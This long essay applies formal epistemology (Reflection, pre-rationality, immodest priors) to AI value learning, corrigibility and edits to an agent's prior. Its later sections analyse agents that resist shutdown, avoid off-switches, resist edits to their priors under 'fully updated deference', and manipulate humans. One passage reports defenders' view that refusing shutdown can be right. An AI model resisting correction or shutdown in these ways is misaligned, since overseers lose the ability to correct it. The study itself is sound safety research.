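Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the paper proves a partial converse. Any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, that makes the same predictions about observations and gives the same expected reward function after every complete history. For the four equally likely combinations of the parents' answers, this counterpart uses mixtures of the banker and doctor reward functions. Where the parents would disagree, the reward function is half banker and half doctor. Where both would say "banker", it is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. After the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, so the expected reward function is the banker function.

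Since the two processes have the same expected reward functions, they also have the same optimal behaviour. In the chess case, the agent would therefore still swap and then lose on purpose under the uninfluenceable equivalent, so the theorem doesn't remove this oddity. An uninfluenceable process ensures that the objective depends on facts about the world, but they may not be the facts the designer had in mind.

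The paper uses the example of a reward function written in an envelope to show a general way to make a process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote there an hour ago cannot influence its objective. If it is told to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write the reward itself. The process becomes uninfluenceable again if the instruction refers to what someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on.

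All of this concerns the agent's own influence on what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues remark that a process that humans can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", but they do not analyse an outside editor. Applying their definitions to one is an inference, and the obvious way of doing so fails to count the edit as rigging. If an operator will set P(C) to 0.5 at noon whatever the agent does, the agent's expected final credence in C is 0.5 under every policy, so the process is unriggable. It is even uninfluenceable, since it matches a rule that gives C a probability of 0.5 in every environment. It becomes riggable only if the agent's actions affect whether the edit takes place.

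To capture the operator's influence, the definition must use the operator's choices in place of the agent's policy. The expected credence is then 0.2 without the edit and 0.5 with it, so the operator can rig the process. Conservation of expected evidence is a more direct test for the edit, because it compares the agent's later credence with its current credence.

### Trusting a future credence

Conservation constrains only the average of an agent's future credences. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stricter rule in 1984, the Reflection principle, which applies to each possible future credence separately:

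P_now(C | P_later(C) = r) = r

Under Reflection, on the supposition that an agent's later credence in a claim will be r, its credence now should be r. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen, 2007) compares this trust in one's future self to treating a weather forecaster as an expert. Someone who fully trusts the forecaster and learns that the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 will give it 0.7 too.

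An agent waiting for one message satisfies Reflection, because it will reach 0.5 only if it hears "slow down", and its present credence in C given "slow down" is 0.5. The coin-flip edit leaves the average credence unchanged but violates Reflection, because the agent should still give C a probability of 0.2 when supposing that the coin will set its credence to 0.3.

van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, also defended a weaker version, in which a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they may later come to hold. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m. The forecaster's own manual implies that, whatever data arrive overnight, the 8 a.m. forecast will be below 20%. Something is clearly wrong with the forecaster's procedures. A certain edit to 0.5 breaks even this weaker requirement, since the only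 credence the agent can have at noon is 0.5 and its present credence is 0.2. The coin-flip edit to 0.1 or 0.3 satisfies it.

The best-known objection to Reflection comes from Christensen. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) retells his case, in which someone knows that tomorrow they will take a drug called LSQ, which gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require them to believe today that they will be able to fly. Briggs sorts the counterexamples to Reflection into six types. In one, which Briggs takes from William Talbott, a diner who is eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget what they ate, and will then give spaghetti only a 10% chance because that is how often they eat it. Reflection would require the diner to give spaghetti a 10% chance even while eating it.

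Briggs's example is the closest to a prior edit. An agnostic considers a doctorate at "William James University", where all the professors hold that belief is a matter of choice, and expects to come out 90% confident that God exists. The agnostic shouldn't treat enrolment as evidence that God exists. The agnostic's standards for judging evidence would change, and on one of the accounts that Meacham distinguishes, an ur-prior represents such standards.

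Van Fraassen originally supported Reflection with a betting argument, which can be applied to the edit. Before the edit, the agent gives C a probability of 0.2, so it regards £0.20 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if C is true, and is willing to sell one. After the edit raises that probability to 0.5, the agent is willing to buy the ticket back for £0.50. It loses £0.30 whether or not C is true. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the case for Reflection on bets. Briggs argues that the loss reveals "self-doubt" instead of incoherence. The agent's present beliefs are consistent, but it suspects that it will stop conditionalizing, and it is right to suspect this if it has good grounds.

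Rescorla denies that violating Reflection exposes an agent to a sure loss, because the argument that it does assumes a bookmaker who can't be mistaken about the agent's later credences. He says there is also no sure loss when the agent is certain of its later credence in advance, but he omits the proof. His result covers agents that keep conditionalizing, so an agent that wrongly expects an edit is safe from a sure loss, but one that the operator actually edits is not.

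### Briggs's repair

Briggs keeps the principle but limits when it applies. Under *Qualified Reflection*, an agent should trust its future credence if it is certain of two things:

1. It will conditionalize. For every body of evidence it might receive, its later credence given that evidence will be the same as its present credence given that evidence.
2. Its evidence will be true. Whatever it later becomes certain of on the basis of observation will be the case.

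Under these conditions, Reflection follows from the probability axioms and three idealising assumptions: the agent knows its own credences, the possible bodies of evidence exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent is certain that conditionalization is the right way to update. The drug can violate either condition. It might make people overreact to ordinary evidence or believe false reports that would justify the conclusion if they were true.

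Editing an agent's prior violates the requirement to conditionalize. The edit raises the agent's credence in C given "slow down" from 0.5 to 0.8, even if all its evidence is true. An agent that foresees the edit therefore has no obligation to adopt its later credence now.

Few agents can be certain that they will always conditionalize, so Briggs adds a version for the rest, *Distorted Reflection*:

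P_now(C | P_later(C) = r) = r − D

D is how far the agent, judging by its present probabilities, expects r to exceed what its evidence will support. In one of Briggs's examples, a magician named Persi will report the result of a fair coin toss. You are 90% sure that Persi knows the result, and you know Persi is eloquent enough to leave you certain of the reported result. Your present credence in heads, given that you will later be certain of heads, should be 0.95, because Persi is either reporting correctly or making a guess that is right half the time. D is therefore 1 − 0.95, or 0.05.

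The formula follows from the probability axioms, so it adds nothing to what an agent's probabilities already imply. It is useful because it separates the part of a future credence that reflects evidence from the part that doesn't. When the edit to 0.5 is certain to happen, D is 0.3 and the agent's present credence stays at 0.2.

D can also be zero for an agent that mishandles its evidence. Suppose the operator will edit the observation model so that the agent stays at 0.2 whichever message it hears. By the agent's present probabilities, 0.2 will be too low if the message is "slow down" and too high if it is "go on". The two errors cancel exactly, so the agent satisfies both Reflection and conservation, even though the edit will stop it from learning. It violates only the requirement to conditionalize. Briggs notes that such cancellation gives an agent no reason to trust its future judgment.

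Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a rule for the cases that Reflection leaves out. If an agent regards a coming change as unfavourable, it should keep its present credence on the supposition that the change will happen. For example, someone who believes their dentist's appointment is on Tuesday should still believe it on the supposition that they will be confused tomorrow and think it is on Wednesday. Spohn leaves it to the agent to judge which changes are favourable. He also argues that no change is neutral, because anyone who foresees a change made for no good reason must see it as arbitrary and therefore unfavourable. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, but it fits the coin-flip edit well.

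### What an agent can say about an edit in advance

An agent should respond differently to foreseeing an edit than to foreseeing evidence. Briggs discusses a scientist who has strong evidence for a new hypothesis but knows that small-town scientists usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs holds that if the scientist expects true and properly weighed evidence to lower their credence to 0.01, they should lower it now. Likewise, an agent certain that genuine evidence would move P(C) to 0.5 should already be at 0.5. If the agent is instead certain that an edit will set P(C) to 0.5, it should stay at 0.2 until then, unless the operator's choice of number depends on what people want, in which case the edit carries information.

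Often the agent won't know whether to expect an edit or a message. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the operator will set its credence in C to 0.5, and that otherwise it will hear one ordinary message. If it later has a credence of 0.5, it could have been edited or could have heard "slow down". The probability of the edit is 0.50 and that of hearing "slow down" is 0.16. C has a probability of 0.2 given the edit and 0.5 given the message, so the agent's current credence in C, conditional on ending at 0.5, should be about 0.27. If the chance of an edit were only 10%, it would be about 0.42.

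The agent can also work out in advance how to correct the credences it will hold after an edit. Suppose the operator edits its prior from 0.2 to 0.5, and it then hears one message, ending at 0.8 after "slow down" or at 0.2 after "go on". Spohn considers cases where a bad change comes before a good one, and suggests that a person can trust only the credence they would have reached without the bad change. For this agent, that means treating a later credence of 0.8 as 0.5, and a later credence of 0.2 as about 0.06, even though 0.2 was its credence before the edit.

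## The argument that an edited prior escapes doubt

An agent that foresees an edit to its prior can plan to discount the credences it will hold afterwards. If nobody warns it, the agent can only judge the edit once it has the new prior, and a short argument concludes that it will then find nothing wrong:

1. An agent can assess a consideration only through its current prior and observation model.
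2. After the edit, its current prior and observation model are the edited ones.
3. The edit is not an event that the agent observes and updates on.

If all three premises hold, the edit cannot look mistaken to the agent. When a message changes the agent's credence, the agent can consult its record and ask whether the speaker was lying. After an edit, it would have to answer any question of that kind using the probabilities that the operator changed. The conclusion applies to bad edits as well as good ones, and to a prior that a programmer got wrong at the start, since the agent doesn't observe that mistake either.

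### Why a prior tends to recommend itself

In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, Lewis (1971) considers someone choosing a method for forming beliefs from evidence. They want the most accurate method, but they need a method to estimate accuracy. Lewis compares this to choosing among consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader would have to pick one to trust before learning which is best. He calls a method "immodest" if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival.

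The care and speed example shows how this protects an edit. Suppose an agent measures the error of a credence in C as its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if people want care and 0 if they want speed. An operator changes the agent's prior from 0.2 to 0.5, and we ask the agent before and after the edit how accurate each number is.

| | Expected error of a credence of 0.2 | Expected error of a credence of 0.5 |
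|---|---|---|
| Judged before the edit, with P(C) = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Judged after the edit, with P(C) = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The agent expects whichever number it currently holds to do better, so it would advise against the edit beforehand and against reversing it afterwards.

Lewis doesn't think that passing this test is a reason to trust a method. A fortune-teller who asks her crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable may well get the answer yes. But failing the test is a defect, because anyone who trusts a method that recommends a rival should switch to that rival.

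Some methods do fail to recommend themselves. Lewis examined a family of methods, due to Rudolf Carnap, that predict the next item by adding λ imaginary items, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the sample already seen. A larger λ makes the method learn more slowly. Under Carnap's measure of accuracy, exactly one value of λ recommends itself on any given evidence, so an agent restricted to this family might notice that someone had changed its λ. But the agent could still settle on a bad value. If it has seen only one item, the self-recommending value is λ = 0, which makes the agent certain that the next item will be of the same kind, and Lewis considers that plainly unreasonable.

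In the essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky accepts that people can examine their own minds only with the minds they have, so their conclusions depend heavily on the prior they start with. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If they think the urn-maker picked the proportion of red at random, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If they think the urn began with ten balls of each colour, it is 7/11. Yudkowsky also imagines minds that expect things to happen less often the more they have happened before. If asked why they keep a prior that has always failed them, these minds could reply that it has always failed before, which by their standards is a reason to expect it to work next time.

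### Edits that leave old beliefs behind

The second premise holds only if the operator changes everything that depended on the old prior. Suppose the operator raises P(C) to 0.5 but overlooks a stored forecast that the next remark will be "slow down" with probability 0.32. Under the agent's observation model, the new prior implies a forecast of 0.5, and the stored forecast implies a P(C) of 0.2. The agent can therefore detect the conflict and work out the old prior from the stored forecast.

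The agent can infer from the conflict that one of the two numbers is wrong, but not which one. It could keep the new prior and raise the forecast. But suppose it also has beliefs about which routes people will choose and what they will complain about, and all of these fit the old prior. It would then have to make many corrections to keep the edit but only one to undo it, so an agent that prefers to make as few corrections as possible would restore the prior to 0.2.

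Yudkowsky gives much the same account of how people lose their religion. While still believers, they notice that their prayers go unanswered or that parts of the creation story don't make sense to them. They can do this without first stepping into a neutral state of mind because their faith leaves most of their ordinary reasoning intact.

An operator who recomputes every dependent belief leaves no such conflict. This is the kind of edit that meets Dietrich and colleagues' standard, under which an agent's beliefs fit the new input and nothing else changes. The cleaner the edit, the better it fits the second premise. (The agent may still make predictions that later turn out badly, and later evidence can then count against the edit.)

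### Agents that know about the edit

The third premise is false for an agent with a model of itself, because that agent can represent the edit. It might keep a log of changes to its memory, or remember holding a different credence yesterday. But knowing about the edit is not enough to make the agent return to its earlier credence.

Suppose the edited agent reads in its log that an operator raised its prior that people want care from 0.2 to 0.5. If it thinks the operator was equally likely to make this change whatever people want, the log entry has a Bayes factor of 1, so the agent stays at 0.5 and conditionalization gives it no reason to reverse the edit. If it thinks the operator was four times more likely to make the change if people want care than if they don't, it moves to 0.8, which is further than the operator intended. To return to 0.2, it needs something more, such as an instruction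 to recompute from a protected copy of the old prior, or a belief that how a prior came about bears on whether to trust it.

An agent may also doubt its own updating in general, without suspecting any particular edit. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would give some probability to its updating going wrong, because it is a physical system in which many things can fail. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general, so a real agent could at best approximate it.

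This kind of doubt can make an agent harder to teach. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected value, but the proof assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize. Neth points out that with any chance of failure, however small, the agent does best to refuse free information in some situations. In the care and speed example, acting at once is worth 4 and listening to one remark first is worth 5.6. But the agent might respond to the remark the wrong way round, going ahead after "slow down" and staying put after "go on". If it thinks the chance of this is more than two in nine, listening is worse than acting at once.

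The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that has no record of the edit and no leftover beliefs that conflict with it. If an agent knows about the edit, whether it doubts the edited prior depends on what it believes about editors and about where priors come from.

### Carey's sign error

The same reasoning applies to a mistake present from the start. Carey built a series of small games to test whether an agent that learns values from a human would still accept correction if its programmers had made an error.

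The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ, and the agent starts out thinking the two values equally likely. The human recommends an action at each step, and the agent assumes that these recommendations are wrong less than 1% of the time. In one game out of ten, a sign error leads the agent to calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The agent assigns zero probability to such an error.

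The faulty agent calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It prefers that action whatever θ is, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games. The human's reward in each of these is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. Even the best possible result in every other game would add only 1.45, for a total of −1.05.

Carey then added a shutdown option, worth 0, that becomes available after the agent has started on the risky path. This doesn't help, because the faulty agent values carrying on at more than 0 under either value of θ, so an order to shut down looks like one of the human's rare mistakes. No set of instructions gives the human a positive expected reward.

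Carey next tried forcing the agent to obey. Every later version in the table does the same, and the last four also let the agent avoid the place where the shutdown button works.

| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does when θ = 1 | Expected reward for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative under any instructions |
| Programmers hard-code obedience | Shuts down | 0.9 under the instructions Carey gives |
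| The agent can also avoid the button | Avoids it | Negative |
| Programmers add a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a sound agent | 0 |
| Programmers compensate the agent for shutting down, and avoiding the button costs it a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| Programmers compensate the agent, and avoiding the button gains it a little | Avoids the button | Negative |

In the version worth 0.9, the human recommends the safe action first and shutdown second. A sound agent takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one starts on the risky path anyway, then has to shut down and earns 0. In the compensated versions, programmers give the agent reward equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down, so that it is indifferent to whether the human presses the button. The result then depends on any trivial disadvantage or advantage of bypassing the button. Carey notes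 that an agent might well gain a little by bypassing it, for example by reusing the button's hardware.

These games use a faulty reward function rather than an edited prior, but Carey says that "with trivial modification" an erroneous prior would cause the same problems. The proofs that value-learning agents defer to people assume that the agent's posterior is correct, and either a wrong prior or a wrong reward function breaks that assumption.

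Carey's remark does not mention that the two errors differ in degree. No message about θ can influence the faulty agent in the game, whereas an agent whose prior for care is too low can still learn if it listens. Suppose people want care and an error has set P(C) to 0.05. In the off-switch version of the example, the agent acts without asking and loses 20, where an agent at 0.2 would have waited and lost 4 on average. If the agent at 0.05 happened to hear "slow down" twice, its P(C) would rise to 0.46 and it would stay put. A wrong prior reproduces Carey's result in full only if it is too extreme for any realistic amount of evidence to overcome, or if it stops the agent from collecting the evidence at all.

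### How the prior decides whether an agent defers

Neth gives an example in which an agent with a sound reward function stops asking. An assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers in line with her preferences, asking first is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better by not asking when ε exceeds about 1.2%.

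The figure depends on the prior. In another version, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Rob's range for the value runs from −40 to 60. The same calculation gives 10 for booking at once and 18 − 26ε for asking, so Rob asks unless Alice's answers mislead more than about 31% of the time. Someone could make Rob tolerate almost no noise just by moving this range up by 30 points, without changing what Rob believes about Alice's honesty.

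Good's theorem still holds for Rob, who would never give anything up to avoid hearing Alice's answer but might not act on it. With the optimistic prior and a 2% chance of a misleading answer, booking is still worth about 2.8 after Alice has said no, so Rob would listen and book anyway. Neth concludes that the off-switch game fails at its original purpose. Uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from writing down exactly the right reward function, but they now have to write down a suitable prior, which is presumably just as hard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether designers could use what they know about human preferences to construct priors that favour deferring.

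An agent's beliefs about how people respond matter as much as its beliefs about what they want. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an agent that can manipulate a person before asking which of three options they prefer. The agent has two models of how manipulation would distort the answer. Whichever model it thinks likelier, it expects to do best by manipulating the person and then correcting for the distortion. The expected value is above 2/3 if it has picked the right model, but −2/3 if it has picked the wrong one, because the correction then makes things worse. Leaving the person alone and doing as they ask would have been worth 2/3 under both models.

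### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky has a more general objection to relying on uncertainty, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two objectives, and achieves 100 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing the wrong one. If it picks one now, it will achieve 50 on average. If people would achieve 60 by themselves after shutting the agent down, it should let them shut it down. But if it can find out which objective is right by consulting people, and this lowers the result by only 5, it does better to stay on, consult them and then act, for a total of 95. So uncertainty gives the agent a reason to consult people, but not necessarily to let them switch it off.

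Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in the off-switch paper that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. Clark infers that an agent's deference depends on where it can get information as well as on how well calibrated it is.

Once the agent has gathered all the evidence worth gathering, its remaining uncertainty no longer affects what it does, and it pursues the probability-weighted average of the surviving objectives. The prior and the observation model determine this average, so they act like a fixed goal specified indirectly, as whatever objective they yield after updating on all the evidence. The agent can predict this, so it has a reason to protect itself before it has finished learning.

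Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. When they try to shut it down, it asks them which colour they like, and after that it no longer needs them.

An agent then resists a change to its prior just as it would resist a change to its goal. In the off-switch version of the care and speed example, an agent with a prior of 0.2 values waiting for the human at 5.6 and acting without asking at 4, so it waits. If it learns that an operator is about to lower its prior to 0.05, which would make it act without asking, it judges that outcome by its current prior and would give up as much as 1.6 to prevent the edit. After the edit, it values acting at 8.5 and waiting at 7.4, so it would give up as much as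 1.1 to stop anyone from restoring the old prior, even though it was right to resist the first change.

The agent resists an edit to its prior because of the edit's effect on its decisions, so it has no such reason to resist an edit that doesn't change what it does. In this game, the agent waits at any prior between one ninth and two thirds, so an edit from 0.2 to 0.5 doesn't change its choice. But when an agent faces many decisions, few edits will leave all of them unchanged.

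### Replies to the objection

Astral Codex Ten published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of something as bad as coloured paperclips only if its prior gave every other objective zero probability, which no sensible designer would do. If the prior excluded the true objective but included one that differed from it by 0.1%, he said, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Russell also argued that staying on to observe is itself an action, so unless the agent already knows that people would allow it, it should propose this and let them refuse.

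Yudkowsky answered that the AI needn't become certain of anything. It stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and Yudkowsky expects that under any learning rule anyone can now state, the average objective at that point would be disastrous for people. A perfect learning rule would produce an AI with the right values, but the AI "still wouldn't let you edit the meta utility function", meaning the rule by which it learns its objective. According to the post, the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

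Some defenders of uncertain objectives therefore consider fully updated deference a weak objection. Suppose the prior gives the true objective a reasonable probability and the agent understands how people's behaviour reflects it. If the agent then refuses to shut down because it can serve people better by staying on, it is right, and people would be worse off if it obeyed. The harmful cases all involve a wrong prior or a wrong observation model. Such mistakes can ruin other approaches too, so on this view they are a separate problem.

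That reply rebuts the claim that uncertainty is useless, but it removes what made uncertainty attractive as a safeguard. Many who press the objection expect designers to get the prior wrong, or expect human behaviour to be too ambiguous to settle what people value even with unlimited data, and they want an agent that accepts correction even then. Uncertainty makes an agent accept correction only to the extent that its prior allows for the correction being right, so the safeguard fails in the situation it was meant for. Carey makes the same point about shutdown buttons, which exist for when every other assurance has failed.

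A more moderate defence is that full updating may be a long way off. In the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one commenter doesn't find the argument from fully updated deference very compelling and rejects uncertainty as a solution for other reasons, but agrees that uncertainty matters only while the agent has something left to learn. During that time, the agent could keep deferring while researchers improved their account of how people err. But researchers would have to either build each improved account into a new system or edit the old one, and editing brings back the agent's incentive to resist.

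### Obedience that doesn't depend on the prior

Carey proposes placing shutdown outside the agent's reasoning about values. A small module, simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously, would detect shutdown commands and override the agent's decisions. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it, even if its prior or reward function is wrong. The versions of the game with an avoidable button show that this condition is hard to meet.

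Later work has tried other ways to meet it. Carey and Everitt suggest restricting the agent to plans under which it would obey a shutdown command, could be shut down without harm, and would leave the human able to recognise when shutdown is needed. They concede that the last two conditions refer to the human's true utility function, which designers don't have. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes acceptance of correction in a small set of values that the agent keeps separate from its task, so nobody has to specify everything people care about. The agent still has to learn to recognise when those values apply, and the paper names the accuracy of what it learns as the main remaining difficulty.

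## When the origin of a prior counts as evidence

An agent that finds an edit in its log has reason to reverse it only if it thinks a prior's origin bears on whether to trust it. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson argues that rational agents must think so. He borrows a case from William Talbott in which someone firmly believes that fleas sing, then learns that the belief came from an experiment that physically altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. Keeping the belief would seem irrational, although the person has learned nothing new about fleas. Hanson later gave a shorter version in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, in which someone who knew that a probe had randomly changed their prior a few minutes ago would probably want to reverse the change.

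### The pre-rationality condition

In the usual Bayesian models, every agent's prior is fixed and known to everyone, so no agent can doubt where its prior came from or assign a probability to having had a different one. To allow this, Hanson places the usual model inside a larger one, where each possibility pairs a state of the world with an assignment of priors to agents. For the care and speed agent, one such possibility is that people want speed and the agent has a prior of 0.99 for care. A pre-prior is a probability distribution over these pairs. It represents what the agent would believe about the world and its own prior before learning which prior it got.

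A prior is pre-rational if it equals the pre-prior updated on the fact that the agent received that prior. For a single agent and any event E,

pre-prior(E | the agent receives prior p) = p(E)

The equation must hold for every prior the agent might have received, not only for the one it has.

An agent that meets this condition must believe that its prior tracks the truth. Hanson illustrates this with two astronomers who have the same data but different priors, and so disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that their own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only if a smaller universe really was more likely. Each must also believe that, once they know their own prior, they can learn nothing more about the universe from the other's. So neither can believe that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was equally likely to have given each of them the other's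 prior.

This conflicts with what most people believe about inheritance. If genes influence optimism, a random process unrelated to whether optimism is warranted may give one child a gene for optimism and a sibling a gene for pessimism. Hanson concludes that someone who accepts this cannot let their prior depend on which gene they got, and that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior. People learn about genetics only after they already have priors, but the condition still applies if both sides of the equation are conditional on that knowledge.

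### A prior chosen by an unrelated coin

Wei Dai applied the condition to an artificial case. A programmer builds an AI with a prior about a future coin toss. An "optimistic" prior gives heads a probability of 0.6, and a "pessimistic" one gives it 0.4. The programmer chooses between them by tossing another coin, and tells the AI how the prior was chosen.

The condition requires the AI's pre-prior to give heads a probability of 0.6 if the AI receives the optimistic prior and 0.4 if it receives the pessimistic one. But if the AI accepts that the programmer chose its prior with an unrelated coin toss, learning which prior it received can't change the probability of heads, so the two probabilities must be equal. The AI could therefore satisfy the condition only by believing something false about the coins, for example that the programmer's coin was 1.5 times as likely to select optimism if the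 later toss was going to land heads as if it was going to land tails.

Telling an optimistic AI to adopt whatever probability its pre-prior gives would not change its beliefs if it built the pre-prior from those beliefs, as it probably would. Its present beliefs give heads a probability of 0.6 whichever prior the programmer had picked, so the pre-prior would also give 0.6. The AI fails the condition only for the case where the programmer picked the pessimistic prior, which this AI never had.

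The blog post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* reports Wei Dai's complaint that the theory defines pre-rationality without explaining how an agent could become pre-rational. The AI breaks no law of probability, so nothing in ordinary Bayesian reasoning leads it to change. The post shares the intuition that something is wrong with the AI's position but offers no rule for correcting it. In the discussion of the post, Hanson replies that it is too much to ask for a method of becoming fully rational from any starting point, but that one can still make progress by collecting constraints one at a time.

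Measuring accuracy helps explain the intuition. If error is the squared distance from the truth, an AI that keeps whichever prior the programmer's coin selects has an average error of 0.26, however the later coin lands. An AI that ignores the programmer's coin and gives heads 0.5 has an error of 0.25, so anyone choosing a policy before the programmer's toss should prefer 0.5. But an AI that already has the optimistic prior expects an error of 0.24 if it stays at 0.6 and 0.25 if it moves to 0.5, so by its own prior it should stay, which is the self-recommendation that Lewis described.

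Schoenfield (2023), in *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, examines why people want to avoid such gambles. On Schoenfield's definition, an agent regards a belief as formed arbitrarily if it thinks it was equally likely to form that belief whether or not the belief is true. A coin toss that sends someone from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 is as likely to move them towards the truth as away from it. Whether someone who cares about the truth should object to the toss depends on how they measure accuracy. The toss raises their expected error from 0.25 to 0.34 if they use squared distance from the truth, but leaves it at 0.5 if they use plain distance. Schoenfield argues that people value accuracy in the first way, partly because they rely on their beliefs for decisions they can't foresee, and so do best to leave their future selves with the probabilities they have now.

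### Riana and Sally

Another case suggests that an agent can sometimes ignore what it would have believed if someone else had made it. Suppose a lottery with three-digit tickets gives out kits for building AIs. Riana, who is rational, wins a kit and builds an AI that gives any ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. The AI knows all this. It also knows that if the draw had gone differently, Sally, who is superstitious, would have won the kit and built an AI that gave her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance.

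By Hanson's definition, Riana's AI isn't pre-rational. Its pre-prior would have to give Sally's ticket a 1 in 10 chance of winning if Sally had built the AI, but Riana's AI thinks the chance would still be 1 in 1,000. The AI seems right about that. It can hold that the AI Sally would have built is irrational, and that this is no reason to revise its own beliefs. Similarly, people today can think they would have had worse beliefs if they had been born in the Dark Ages, and still not doubt the beliefs they have now.

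Riana's AI can count the digits on the tickets, so it has a reason for its figure besides having received it. Wei Dai's optimistic AI has no such reason for 0.6, and could only object that its pessimistic counterpart's number differs from its own. An AI could use Riana's defence to dismiss any alternative prior, so the defence is only as good as the independent support for the AI's own prior.

### Treating an edit as a message from the editor

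If the origin of a prior matters, an agent that discovers an edit can treat it like a remark and consider how likely the editor was to write that number under each hypothesis. Suppose the care and speed agent had a prior of 0.2 for care, has heard no messages, and finds that an editor has written P(C) = 0.99. It believes that editors write 0.99 with probability 0.9 if people want care and 0.3 if people want speed, so the Bayes factor is 3. If the agent still has its old odds of 1 to 4, it updates them to 3 to 4. Its probability for care is then about 0.43, which is higher than its original 0.2 but much lower than the 0.99 the editor wrote.

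The result depends on what the agent believes about the editor and on which odds it starts from.

| What the agent believes about the editor | Writes 0.99 if C | Writes 0.99 if S | Result from the old odds | Result from the edited odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually knows what people want | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.997 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Equally likely to be either of these | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.994 |
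| Tends to mislead | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.97 |

An agent that starts from its old odds treats an edit chosen by coin toss as no evidence and returns to 0.2. If it thinks the editor tends to mislead, it ends up giving care less probability than it did before the edit. An agent that starts from the edited odds counts the edit twice, because it multiplies those odds by the evidence that the editor wrote them, and so it stays close to 0.99 in every row.

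Starting from the old odds, the agent needs a Bayes factor of 396 to endorse 0.99, slightly more than four "slow down" messages would supply. If an editor writes 0.99 nine times in ten when people want care, the editor can write it only once in 440 times when people want speed. Few agents would have grounds to believe that an editor is that reliable.

In practice, an agent can form a pre-prior if it has kept a copy of its old odds and has beliefs about editors. Together, these determine the joint probability of each objective and each edit. Updating the joint probabilities on the edit gives the figures in the fourth column. The agent satisfies the pre-rationality condition only if it replaces 0.99 with the result.

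It is less clear whether this reasoning covers changes to values. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* observes that when two people discover that they differ only because of genetic chance, averaging their beliefs seems reasonable but averaging their values doesn't, even though the line between beliefs and values is blurred. Wei Dai holds that if the argument works for probabilities, it should work for utilities too, and Hanson disagrees. The care and speed agent's P(C) is a belief about what people want, and there is a fact for it to match. If an editor instead changed how much the agent values the fast manoeuvre in each case, the agent would need an account of what those values should match before it could ask whether the editor's choice was evidence.

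### Influences on how people judge evidence

Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. An irrelevant influence on a belief is a cause that has no bearing on whether the belief is true. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that his contemporaries who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by the meanings of their words, and synthetic ones. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments.

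*Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) argues that the right response depends on how the influence worked. Suppose both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at each trust the local experts more than those standards allow. Cohen should then lose confidence, because he has probably violated his own standards. He is like a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the plane is high enough to cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment without the pilot feeling it. Even a pilot who calculated correctly should now doubt the answer.

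Elga argues that if the two universities instead teach different standards, and students at each apply them perfectly, Cohen has no special reason for doubt. He may feel uneasy because at least one set of standards must be wrong and he can't show independently that his are right. But nobody can show independently that their most basic standards are right, so discovering the influence only draws his attention to a sceptical problem he already had.

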